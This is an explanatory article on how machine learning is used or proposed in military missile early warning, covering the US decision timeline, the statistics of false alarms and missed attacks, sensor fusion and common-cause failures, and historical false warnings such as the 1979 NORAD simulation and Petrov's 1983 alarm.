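# How artificial intelligence can fail in military early warning, and how to weigh its benefits against its risks

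## How missile warning works and where machine learning enters

Military early warning is the part of a country's defences that detects an attack and reports it to leaders. It includes sensors, computers, people and procedures. For states with nuclear weapons, the most important threat is an attack by ballistic missiles, which fly between continents in about half an hour, so a warning system has minutes to establish what is happening. The system can fail through a false alarm, which is a report of an attack when there is none, or a missed attack, which is a real attack reported too late or not at all.

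In the United States, early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. Computers have sorted warning data since the Cold War, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote. Machine-learning software instead learns its behaviour from examples. Armed forces and their contractors now use, test or propose it at several points between the sensor and the president. Governments classify most of the technical detail, and the public record consists of contract notices, press releases, testimony and the accounts of former officers, which vary widely in reliability.

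Warning can also be strategic, meaning intelligence that an attack may be coming, or tactical, meaning notice that an attack is already under way. In *On the Precipice*, a study of American NC3, Hays (2026) imagines a crisis in which intelligence reports show Russia dispersing mobile missiles and raising the alert level of its forces. Analysts can debate this strategic warning for hours or days. If a satellite then detected a launch, that would be tactical warning, and the debate would have to end within minutes.

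### One missile, minute by minute

The clearest public timeline of the American response to a Russian intercontinental missile is an unofficial one in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). Blair drew on his background as a missile launch officer to write it.

An infrared satellite detects a rocket's hot plume about one minute after launch, and the engines burn for four to seven minutes. The Space Force has just retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which had watched for launches since 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) remains in service while the next generation arrives.

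The data go immediately to warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, at US Strategic Command and at the Pentagon. Computers there group successive detections that appear to come from one moving object into a track, and match tracks from different sensors. Officers then judge the result. According to Blair, the teams must report by minute four whether their confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat is none, medium or high. Much of this is routine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account, describes NORAD's command director contacting sensor sites around the world after a missile launch while the Pentagon opened a conference call. The staff routinely did the same for foreign launches.

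If confidence in the warning is medium or high, staff notify the president between minutes four and nine and connect whichever advisers they can reach. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers as participants, with the head of Strategic Command explaining the options. Only the president can order a launch. Blair places the briefing on the threat and the possible responses between minutes nine and ten.

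Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, between minutes ten and fifteen. The main northern sites, in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, cover the short routes over the pole. Their data confirm or cast doubt on the satellite report and let computers refine the predicted impact points. The president has until about minute seventeen to decide.

The radar step provides much of the system's protection against error. The United States has long followed a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two types of sensor that rely on different physics should confirm an attack. An infrared satellite measures heat, and a radar measures reflected radio waves. Sunlight glinting off high cloud may resemble a missile plume in infrared data, but it does not produce the radar track of a warhead. The second sensor adds less safety if both can be wrong at the same time for the same reason.

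The rule has limits. By Blair's timings, the president hears of the threat, and probably receives the briefing, before any radar could have detected the missiles, so the first conversation relies on infrared data alone. Hays also notes that the United States has closed southern-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves it more exposed to missiles arriving from the south. Radar confirmation of such an attack might come late or not at all.

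### Why the minutes are scarce

Missiles in silos do not move, and an attacker knows where they are, so a country that wants to use them after an attack has begun must launch them before the incoming warheads land. Firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it arrives is called launch on warning. Hays calls it "launch on tactical warning" and uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, uses "launch under attack" for firing before the warheads hit.

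Launch on warning became more practical as sensors improved. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, early radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice and a rudimentary ability to launch before incoming missiles struck, and warning satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s. Later releases from the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Carter and Reagan administrations then wrote it into the nuclear war plan. It remains an option rather than a commitment, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first detonations or ride out the whole attack.

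On Blair's timeline, the president must decide by minute seventeen. Warheads begin to land at minute 27 to 30, and the silo-based missiles need the last five minutes before that to get away. Before those five minutes, their crews need about two minutes to authenticate the order and prepare, and the Pentagon needs about two to format and send it. If radar confirmation comes at minute fifteen, the president has two minutes to weigh an attack that both kinds of sensor have confirmed. Lewis, who runs a non-proliferation programme at the James Martin Center, gives a similar estimate of two to three minutes at best.

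Little of this pressure comes from the submarines, because an attacker cannot easily find them. In Blair's timeline they begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first warheads have landed. A president willing to lose the silos would have longer to decide. But giving up launch on warning would not remove all the pressure, since an attack could also target the leaders themselves. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, singles this out as the most worrying case for decision time. Missiles fired from enemy submarines close to the coast would shorten every step.

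### Four kinds of software

*Rule-based automation* is the oldest approach. An engineer writes a rule that reports a track if it is brighter than a set level, lasts longer than a set time and climbs along a path a missile could follow. Anyone with access can read the rule and work out what it will do with a given input, but it can fail in cases its author did not foresee. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of thirty specialists, calls such systems "classic AI" and describes the United States as already using them to combine tactical warning data from several command centres.

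A *trained classifier* takes measurements of one object, such as its speed, altitude and brightness, and returns a label ("missile" or "not a missile") with a score. Engineers supply thousands of correctly labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Engineers do not write the rule that separates the two classes, and they cannot easily work it out from those numbers afterwards. People still choose the threshold, which is the minimum score at which an object is reported to an operator. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the chance of filtering out a real missile. The score can be read as a probability only if it is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about nine in ten of the objects that score 0.9 turn out to be missiles.

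A *fusion model* combines several sources into one estimate. Rules can also do this, for example by matching two detections whose positions and times agree within a margin. A trained fusion model instead derives from past data which signals tend to occur together and how much weight to give each source, which may extract more information from weak signals. Merging the sources can also weaken dual phenomenology, because an officer who sees one score may no longer notice that the satellite and the radar disagree. According to Hays, fusion software must preserve the corroboration that independent sensors provide.

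A *language model*, which is what chatbots run on, is trained on text and produces text. It could summarise a stack of intelligence reports or draft an answer to a commander's question, so it is closer to strategic warning than to detecting a rocket's plume. Its output is just as fluent when the evidence is weak. A *decision-support system* is any software that summarises information or suggests options but does not itself decide, and it may contain any of the four.

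### Used, tested or proposed

The table sets the public evidence on machine learning against Blair's timings for the American chain.

| Step | Minutes after launch | Public status of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared detection and tracking | 1 to 4 | In use, by the contractor's account; a separate filter for false tracks reached development, with adoption unconfirmed |
| Correlation of tracks and other data | from 1 | Rule-based fusion in use; trained fusion sought in 2026 |
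| Assessment by officers | by 4 | Decision aids tested on a small scale |
| Conference with leaders | 4 to 10 | Proposed |
| Radar confirmation | 10 to 15 | Prototype work for missile-defence radars |
| Decision | by 17 | No known use |

The best-documented project uses machine learning to separate real infrared missile tracks from false ones. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force article, reports that personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A team led by Anita McCorvey won an internal competition with its plan for the project, which received a budget of $5.4 million. The algorithms compare dozens of features of each track in real time. In a proof of concept on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team found that the software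 could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. At that rate, an operator would still face about 240 false alarms for each real event.

The finding that no real events were lost is harder to judge, because Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. At the ratio operators normally see, about eighty would be real, and losing none of eighty would be modest evidence when a single loss could matter enormously. The team may have added many more real tracks for the test.

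Northrop Grumman built the software. Sodders's account for the Space Force says it reduces the number of false events that reach operators. In a January 2024 interview with C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, John Stengel of Northrop Grumman instead described software that would mark a track as probably not a missile but still show it to the operator. The difference affects the risk, because operators can't catch the software's mistakes in tracks it hides, but they can overrule a label if they still examine tracks marked "probably false". Both accounts could be true if they describe different settings in the same product.

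The Space Force planned to accept the software into operations by early 2025, but no public confirmation that it did so has surfaced. The service did announce a larger change. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new data processing from FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), a ground system that handles data from SBIRS and is meant to handle the satellites that follow it. Space Operations Command said the delivery improved speed, accuracy and cyber-resilience. The claim that FORGE uses machine learning comes from the contractor, SciTec. One of its executives spoke of "AI/ML throughout the stack" in a release that SpaceWar carried, and SciTec's president repeated the point a year later in Firefly Aerospace's announcement, *Firefly's SciTec Achieves Operational Milestone for U.S. Space Force FORGE System*.

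So machine learning probably processes live American warning data today. But the two statements come from a company with a product to sell, and we can't tell from them which tasks the models perform. Cleaning noise from an image is much less consequential than deciding which tracks an officer sees. SciTec also says the new processing made the system more sensitive. Stengel pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so an improvement at this step adds to the sorting work at the next.

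There is less evidence about the later stages of the chain. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes an aid for people who interpret infrared tracks, with a classifier, a filter for false data and a tool for comparing a track with past ones. Its developers trained it on synthetic data and tried it with six Space Force operators. A trial of that size can show whether people can work with the screen, but it is far too small to measure rare errors. For radars used in missile defence, a task related to missile warning, a 2020 award notice on the contract-listing site Inknowvation describes prototype algorithms to screen out harmless objects. The contractor had by then demonstrated them only on a surrogate problem.

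The ambition now is to use trained models to combine data from many sources. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The office wants software that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. Every output should include a confidence score, a visible line of reasoning and a record of where the data came from.

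The alerts must support three workflows. With an analyst in the loop, a person handles each alert before it leads to any action. With a human on the loop, the process runs while a person monitors it and can intervene. In an automated workflow, the alert goes directly to other software, so the call includes machine-to-machine connections for command-and-control systems. The Defense Innovation Unit leaves the choice among the three to later users.

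Proposals were due on 24 September, so these are capabilities the office wants, not ones it has fielded. The project description doesn't mention a nuclear mission, and Military Times presented the call in the context of the missile and drone wars in Ukraine and Iran, where overworked crews must ration expensive interceptors. The project still matters for nuclear warning because the same sensors and missiles may be involved. It would merge intelligence reports with sensor feeds, which mixes strategic with tactical warning, so an analyst's expectation of an attack could raise the score of an ambiguous track. The office also asks for "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects where the data are degraded, which is where high confidence is hardest to justify.

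Experts disagree about whether AI is already part of American nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought its use in adjacent systems almost certain. Yet specialists at a Federation of American Scientists workshop the same year broadly agreed that AI was already present in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as NC3. The US government's own list of NC3 functions, which Hays reproduces from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, begins with detection and warning, so a classifier in the infrared ground system would be part of NC3. Shanahan's statement holds up better for the stages at which leaders confer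 and decide, which are also the stages that official pledges of human control mainly address.

### Russia and China

The public record on the other two large nuclear powers covers hardware and doctrine much better than software. Russia operates warning satellites and a ring of large ground radars. Public sources do not establish whether trained models sort their data, or how much of the process between its sensors and its commanders is automated.

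According to Wikipedia's *Launch on warning*, the US Defense Department judged in 2024 that China was shifting towards a launch-on-warning posture, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency reported in November 2025 that the infrastructure and command structures for it already existed. These are a rival's estimates. If they are right, Chinese officers face the same shortage of time that makes automation attractive in the United States. That would give China a motive to use machine learning, but it does not show that China does. Shanahan found no evidence of such use in either country, but the programmes are so secret that it could exist without public evidence.

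### What advocates expect to gain

Agahi (2026), who is not an enthusiast, lists the main benefits people hope for from machine learning in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Software could sort tracks by speed, shape and altitude, sparing operators many false ones. A model could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. It could also monitor the sensors for odd patterns in their readings and detect a faulty instrument before anyone mistakes its output for an attack. This last use is attractive because technical faults have caused several past false warnings, and because an error by the fault detector need not keep any information from the officer.

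The most ambitious claim for AI in early warning is that it would give leaders more time to think. Hays argues that well-designed systems could make warning data clearer and thereby allow longer conferences among more people. In Blair's timeline, three minutes pass between the first infrared detection and the officers' report, and faster sorting could save part of that time. Notifying the president and getting advisers onto a call takes the next five minutes, which no classifier will shorten. Radars also cannot detect the missiles until they come into view. AI could therefore save at most about three minutes at the start of the warning process, and the stronger argument is that leaders would have better information in the same amount of time. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop added that governments could gain decision time in other ways, including changes of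 doctrine, and that nobody had compared the risks. Some also feared that fast analysis would encourage fast decisions and cancel any time saved.

All these benefits assume that the component works. When it does not, people often confuse the failure mode with its cause or consequence. A failure mode is the particular way in which a component stops doing its job. The cause is whatever brought that about, and the consequence is the effect on the rest of the system. For example, the failure mode might be that a classifier labels the track of a real missile as false. The cause might be a new type of missile whose plume resembles nothing in the training data, a damaged sensor or deliberate deception. The consequence depends on the rest of the chain. If the officer checks the track anyway, they lose a few seconds, but if the software has hidden it, the first warning may come from the radars at minute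 ten or later, when most of the time for deliberation is gone.

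## False alarms, missed attacks and the arithmetic of rare events

US Strategic Command set rules for both false alarms and missed attacks in a 2011 instruction on missile warning. Peter Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a commentary for the Nautilus Institute. Under the instruction, a crew makes a "false report" if it sends a missile report when nothing happened or when the event did not meet the reporting criteria, and commits a "mission failure" if it fails to report a real missile event. The command treats the balance between detecting events and sending mistaken reports as adjustable, but accepts that the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated".

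It also sets that balance differently for two missions. Short-range missiles in a regional war leave little time to take cover, so regional commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. Strategic Command requires "unambiguous" warning when a report could lead to a nuclear decision. The same infrared satellites serve both missions, so the difference is in how much evidence a crew needs before it reports.

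### Moving the threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of military work on radar, describes this choice mathematically. It reduces the evidence about an object to a single number, such as a classifier's score for an infrared track. Harmless objects mostly score low and missiles mostly score high, but the two groups overlap because some sunlit clouds look like missile plumes and some plumes are faint. Lowering the reporting threshold catches more faint missiles but also reports more clouds as missiles.

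*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms with mammograms. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer exceeds 5%, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2% using the same images, they might find 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women.

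The table applies the idea to missile tracks. Its figures are illustrative, calculated as if the scores for missiles and for harmless objects formed two bell curves of equal width. The average missile scores three standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width) above the average harmless object on the weaker detector, and four on the better one.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless score | False alarms per 1,000 harmless objects, either detector | Missed per 1,000 missiles, weaker detector | Missed per 1,000 missiles, better detector |
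|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 23 | 1 |
| 2 | 23 | 159 | 23 |
| 3 | 1 | 500 | 159 |

Each column shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed missiles for one detector. With the weaker detector, an operator who wants almost no false alarms will miss half the missiles.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every threshold. The horizontal axis gives the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless objects that the detector reports. The vertical axis gives the share of missiles it reports. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the detector reports nothing, and ends at the top right, where it reports everything. A detector that guessed at random would follow the diagonal between those corners. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve.

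A better detector has a higher curve, so it can reduce both kinds of error. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the weaker detector makes 67 errors of each kind per 1,000 objects, and the better one makes 23.

Engineers often summarise a curve by the area beneath it. Swets and colleagues explain that this area equals the chance that the detector scores a real case higher than a harmless one. By this measure the weaker detector scores 98% and the better one 99.8%, but the weaker one still misses half of all missiles at the strictest threshold in the table. A warning system has to operate near that threshold, so a high score averaged over the whole curve is poor evidence that the system is good enough.

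In a test, the Space Force's experimental filter removed 80% of false tracks without losing a real one. If that result held in service, the filter would be a better detector. But if it discarded some real missiles, part of the reduction in false tracks would come from a stricter threshold. Counting the false tracks removed cannot distinguish these cases, because the operator's workload falls in both.

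Waiting can also reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, since a longer track or a radar detection adds evidence, provided that the report still arrives in time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a mathematical model of intelligence warning that treats the timing of a warning as a balance between false and missed alerts. That balance depends on how much notice the response plans need.

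People also move their thresholds after painful mistakes. In May 1987 an American warship in the Persian Gulf, the USS Stark, failed to detect two Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, thinks this probably made captains in the area more willing to treat an aircraft as hostile. Fourteen months later another American warship, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The sequence fits the theory, but two incidents are not enough to show that the first contributed to the second.

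Countries may also differ in which error they most want to avoid. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. The Chinese-language writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. If Chinese engineers built that preference into a warning system, it would produce more false alarms than an equally good system with a stricter threshold.

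### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

An officer who receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true. The detector's error rates do not answer that question, because the answer also depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen. Bayes' theorem combines them:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance that an attack is under way given that the alarm has sounded. The right side contains the chance that a real attack triggers the alarm, the chance of an attack before taking the alarm into account, and the overall chance of an alarm, true or false.

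The figures in this example are illustrative, since no public source gives the real ones. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and the system detects 99% of attacks but also produces one false alarm a year serious enough to reach leaders. Over 100,000 such years, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and produce 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real.

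Better detection hardly changes this. If the system caught all 100 attacks, about one alarm in 1,000 would still be true. But if engineers cut false alarms tenfold, to one a decade, 99 of about 10,100 alarms would be true, or about one in 100.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the same problem in software that detects break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small network that produces a million log entries a day, about twenty of which come from two intrusions. If the software flagged all twenty and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless entries, about two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. He concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful such software can be.

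The base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title is the common habit of ignoring how rare an event is when judging evidence for it. He admits that the result surprised him too. Judging a system by its percentage of correct answers encourages this mistake. In the example above, a missile-warning system that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of years but miss every attack.

Axelsson's assumptions about operators are less certain than his arithmetic. He drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, but he found no experiments on network security staff. Missile-warning crews train for the rare case and follow set procedures, so they may stay attentive for longer. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that, because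 false alarms are so numerous, analysts should study them as closely as real intrusions. This advice suits early warning, where crews can examine false alarms but have no sample of missed nuclear attacks to study.

### The same alarm in a crisis

Attacks are more likely in a crisis, which changes the base rate. Suppose the chance of an attack during one tense week is 1%, and the system still averages one false alarm a year. Over 10,000 such weeks there would be 100 attacks, 99 true alarms and about 192 false ones, so about 34% of alarms would be true. After the tenfold cut there would be about 19 false alarms, and about 84% of alarms would be true.

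The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Chance of attack | Alarm is true, with one false alarm a year | Alarm is true, with one false alarm a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 over an ordinary year | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% in a crisis week | 5% | 34% |
| 1% in a crisis week | 34% | 84% |
| 10% in a crisis week | 84% | 98% |

In every row, the improvement multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by ten. In an ordinary year, an alarm is almost certainly false with either system, so an officer would be right to doubt it. In a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous, the same improvement can make a doubtful alarm convincing. False alarms become rarer, but those that still occur in a crisis are more believable.

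This could cancel the benefit. Suppose leaders would launch on a warning only if they thought it more likely than not to be true. Over 10,000 weeks, each with a 1% chance of attack, they would disregard every alarm from the older system, including all 192 false ones. They would act on every alarm from the improved system. They would therefore respond to 99 real attacks that they would previously have disbelieved, but they would also launch on 19 false alarms, up from none with the older system.

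Real leaders do not follow such a sharp rule, so the effect would be less extreme. If false alarms become ten times rarer, the risk of a launch on a false alarm rises only if leaders become more than ten times as likely to act on each one. A president who already believed every alarm could not become more trusting, so the risk would fall tenfold. Greater credibility creates the most danger with leaders who were properly sceptical before.

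The calculation also assumes that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis than in peacetime, which there are good reasons to doubt. Swets and colleagues show that the best threshold for reporting an event falls as the event becomes more likely, so a crew that followed the theory would report weaker evidence in a crisis. According to Peter Hayes, Strategic Command's instruction required regional warning crews to take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but let the site commander allow a single action in a crisis or war. A crisis may also involve kinds of activity that were missing from a model's training data.

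If false alarms became ten times more frequent during the crisis, an alarm from the improved system would be true 34% of the time instead of 84%. An officer who relied on the system's peacetime record would be far too confident. The base rate is just as uncertain, because nobody can measure the chance of a nuclear attack in a particular week. Moving one row up or down among the table's crisis weeks changes the probability that an alarm is true as much as the tenfold improvement in software does.

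### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology can reduce false alarms because a second sensor can check the first one's report. Suppose that in a given situation the satellites and the radars each have a 0.001 chance of wrongly indicating an attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Two sensors are independent if an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. Errors caused by glinting sunlight nearly meet this condition, because the glint misleads only the infrared sensor. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons, describes a bright reflection that appeared when the sun, the Earth and an infrared satellite were almost exactly in line.

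Other causes can affect both sensors. A harmless research rocket produces a real plume and radar track, so both sensors could detect it correctly while the people or software interpreting the data mistook it for an attack. A fault in a computer that receives both feeds could corrupt them both. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail at once.

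Their simplest model divides each component's errors into independent errors and errors with a shared cause. The fraction with a shared cause is called the beta factor. If each sensor errs with a probability of 0.001 and the beta factor is 1%, shared causes make both sensors wrong with a probability of 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. Independent errors coincide about once in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million, roughly eleven times what it would be if all errors were independent.

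| Share of errors with a common cause | Both sensors wrong, per million situations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 30% | 300 |

Engineering practice suggests that 1% is optimistic. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts typical beta factors for well-designed backup equipment at about 1% to 10%, and higher when components share an environment, a design or maintenance. A scoring method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital controls in nuclear power plants, gives a beta factor of about 30% to a system with the worst mark in every category.

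These values mostly describe similar equipment doing the same job. A satellite and a radar have much less in common, so their shared fraction could be below 1%. The computers, training and assumptions behind the two sensors may have more in common than the sensors do.

Shared causes of error also make a second report weaker evidence. If errors are independent, the radars have a 0.1% chance of being wrong when the satellites are wrong. If 1% of each system's errors come from a shared cause (a beta factor of 1%), that chance rises to about 1.1%. An officer who treats the two reports as independent gives the second one about eleven times too much weight. Making each sensor ten times more accurate would not fully solve the problem, because it would reduce independent double errors a hundredfold but shared ones only tenfold.

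Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack also leaves more real attacks unconfirmed. If each sensor detects 99% of real attacks and they miss different ones, about 2% will not be confirmed by both, compared with 1% missed by one sensor alone. Using two sensors improves the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks if they fail for different reasons, but does not eliminate it.

### One model for both feeds

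A model that fuses the infrared and radar data could itself become a shared cause. If its developers trained it mainly on simulated attacks in which a strong infrared signal always accompanied a real missile, it might learn to weight the infrared data so heavily that a false plume produced a high score even when the radar detected little. An error in the clock or map coordinates that the model used for both feeds could have a similar effect. No public record documents such a failure in a missile-warning system, but both are ordinary software failures.

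Authors linked to the Chinese military, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have published designs that combine data from several sensors into one judgement about whether an object is a ballistic missile. Richter and Tom warn that this can make it harder to tell which type of sensor made a detection. Under time pressure, operators may then rely on a high-confidence combined score instead of checking whether two separate systems agree. Richter and Tom infer from this research, and from a wider emphasis on speed, that China probably lacks a firm rule of dual phenomenology. But journal articles are weak evidence about operational rules, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that a military could fuse data and still require separate confirmation.

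The statistical case for fusion is good. A rule that relies on two yes-or-no verdicts discards information, because it treats a near miss the same as no signal at all. A fused model can use the strength of both signals. Suppose two independent measurements are each as good as the weaker detector in the first table. With the threshold halfway between the averages, one measurement alone gives 67 errors of each kind per 1,000 objects, while the best combination of the two gives about 17. Richter and Tom add that fusion can dampen noise in one sensor and keep the system working if that sensor fails.

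Engineers can try to keep some of these gains by building one model that assesses only infrared data and another that assesses only radar data, using different teams, methods and training examples for each. Richter and Tom call this arrangement "dual algorithms" and would count it as a sign that a country still practised dual phenomenology. The system could also display a fused score as advice alongside the two models' verdicts. The Pentagon's 2026 call for fusion software requires a record of data sources, which would help an officer check the inputs but would not make the model's reasoning independent.

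Separate models can still fail together. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), another study of nuclear plant controls, concludes that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them. For example, two teams might build their models using the same simulation of an enemy missile or the same mistaken intelligence about how an attack would begin.

The choice between the designs depends on how accurate the fused model is and how often the separate models fail together. Suppose each separate model raises a false alarm in one situation in 1,000, and the fused model is ten times better. The fused model would raise a false alarm 100 times in a million. Two separate models that shared 5% of their errors would both raise one about 51 times in a million, so keeping them separate would be safer. If they shared 10%, the two designs would be about equal,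 and above that the fused model would produce fewer false alarms.

The shared fraction is also the harder of the two numbers to find. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), engineers usually know much about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together. Developers of warning software could give two models the same difficult cases and count how often both are wrong, but the test would count only failures from shared causes that the developers had thought to include.

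## Past false warnings and what stopped them

Past false warnings reveal failures that developers might never think to test for. Five of the best known came from a moonrise that a radar in Greenland registered as a missile attack in 1960, a simulated attack that appeared on live American screens in 1979, a faulty chip in 1980, sunlight that Soviet satellites registered as missile launches in 1983, and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. None of them involved machine learning, so we can only infer whether a trained model would have prevented the error, repeated it or made it worse. The answer depends mainly on whether the error arose at the sensor, in the warning computers, on the way to other command posts, or in how people read a correct detection.

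### Seven conferences a day

In 1980 the United States had four main command posts for missile warning: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and an alternate centre in Maryland. When something unusual appeared, their duty officers held a "missile display conference". If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people and began steps to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president.

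*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the false alarms, gives counts of these calls. Officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They held another 147 over detections that might have threatened North America, bringing the total to about seven conferences a day. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

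Two of the four false warnings began with real objects, a decaying rocket body in October 1979 and a Soviet training launch in March 1980. The other two, in November 1979 and June 1980, began with false data inside the warning system.

### The moon and the sun

In October 1960 a new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), people quickly understood that the report was false. Its brief account does not mention an alert of nuclear forces or identify the check that revealed the error.

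Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that satellites had detected one American missile, and later four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the warning false. He believed an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radars had detected nothing after several minutes. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about the alarm at the time, but no order to retaliate followed. Investigators later blamed a rare alignment of sunlight, high cloud and the satellites' orbits. Engineers corrected the problem by checking the data against a satellite in a different orbit.

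In both cases the system labelled a harmless signal as a missile. A trained classifier has the best chance of helping with this kind of error, because reflections recur and each one adds an example to learn from. The Space Force's experimental filter for infrared tracks does this kind of classification. A classifier trained on years of Soviet satellite data might well have recognised the glint.

But the satellites were new in 1983, as the radar was in 1960, so there were few examples of such false signals to train on. A classifier not trained on them could easily have made the same error, a problem known as distribution shift. It could have made matters worse if it had also given the glint a high score and the officer had trusted that score over his own doubts. Once engineers knew that the radar could detect the moon, they did not need machine learning to deal with it, because a simple rule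 can account for the moon's predictable position.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to other command centres. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. A National Security Archive headline gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, a total that may include land-based ones.

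The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but detecting no attack. Brown wrote that the conference reached a firm conclusion in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

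The cause is less certain than many retellings suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats a common version, in which a technician put a training tape into the computer by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion and says NORAD was testing its computers with attack-simulation software when the simulation somehow moved to the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

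A trained model that received the same data would probably have repeated this error. Exercise designers make simulated attacks look real, and developers would have to train a warning model largely on simulated nuclear attacks because they have no sensor data from a real one. The model might therefore have scored the exercise as very likely to be a real attack. Displaying that score beside 200 missile tracks would have made the false warning more persuasive.

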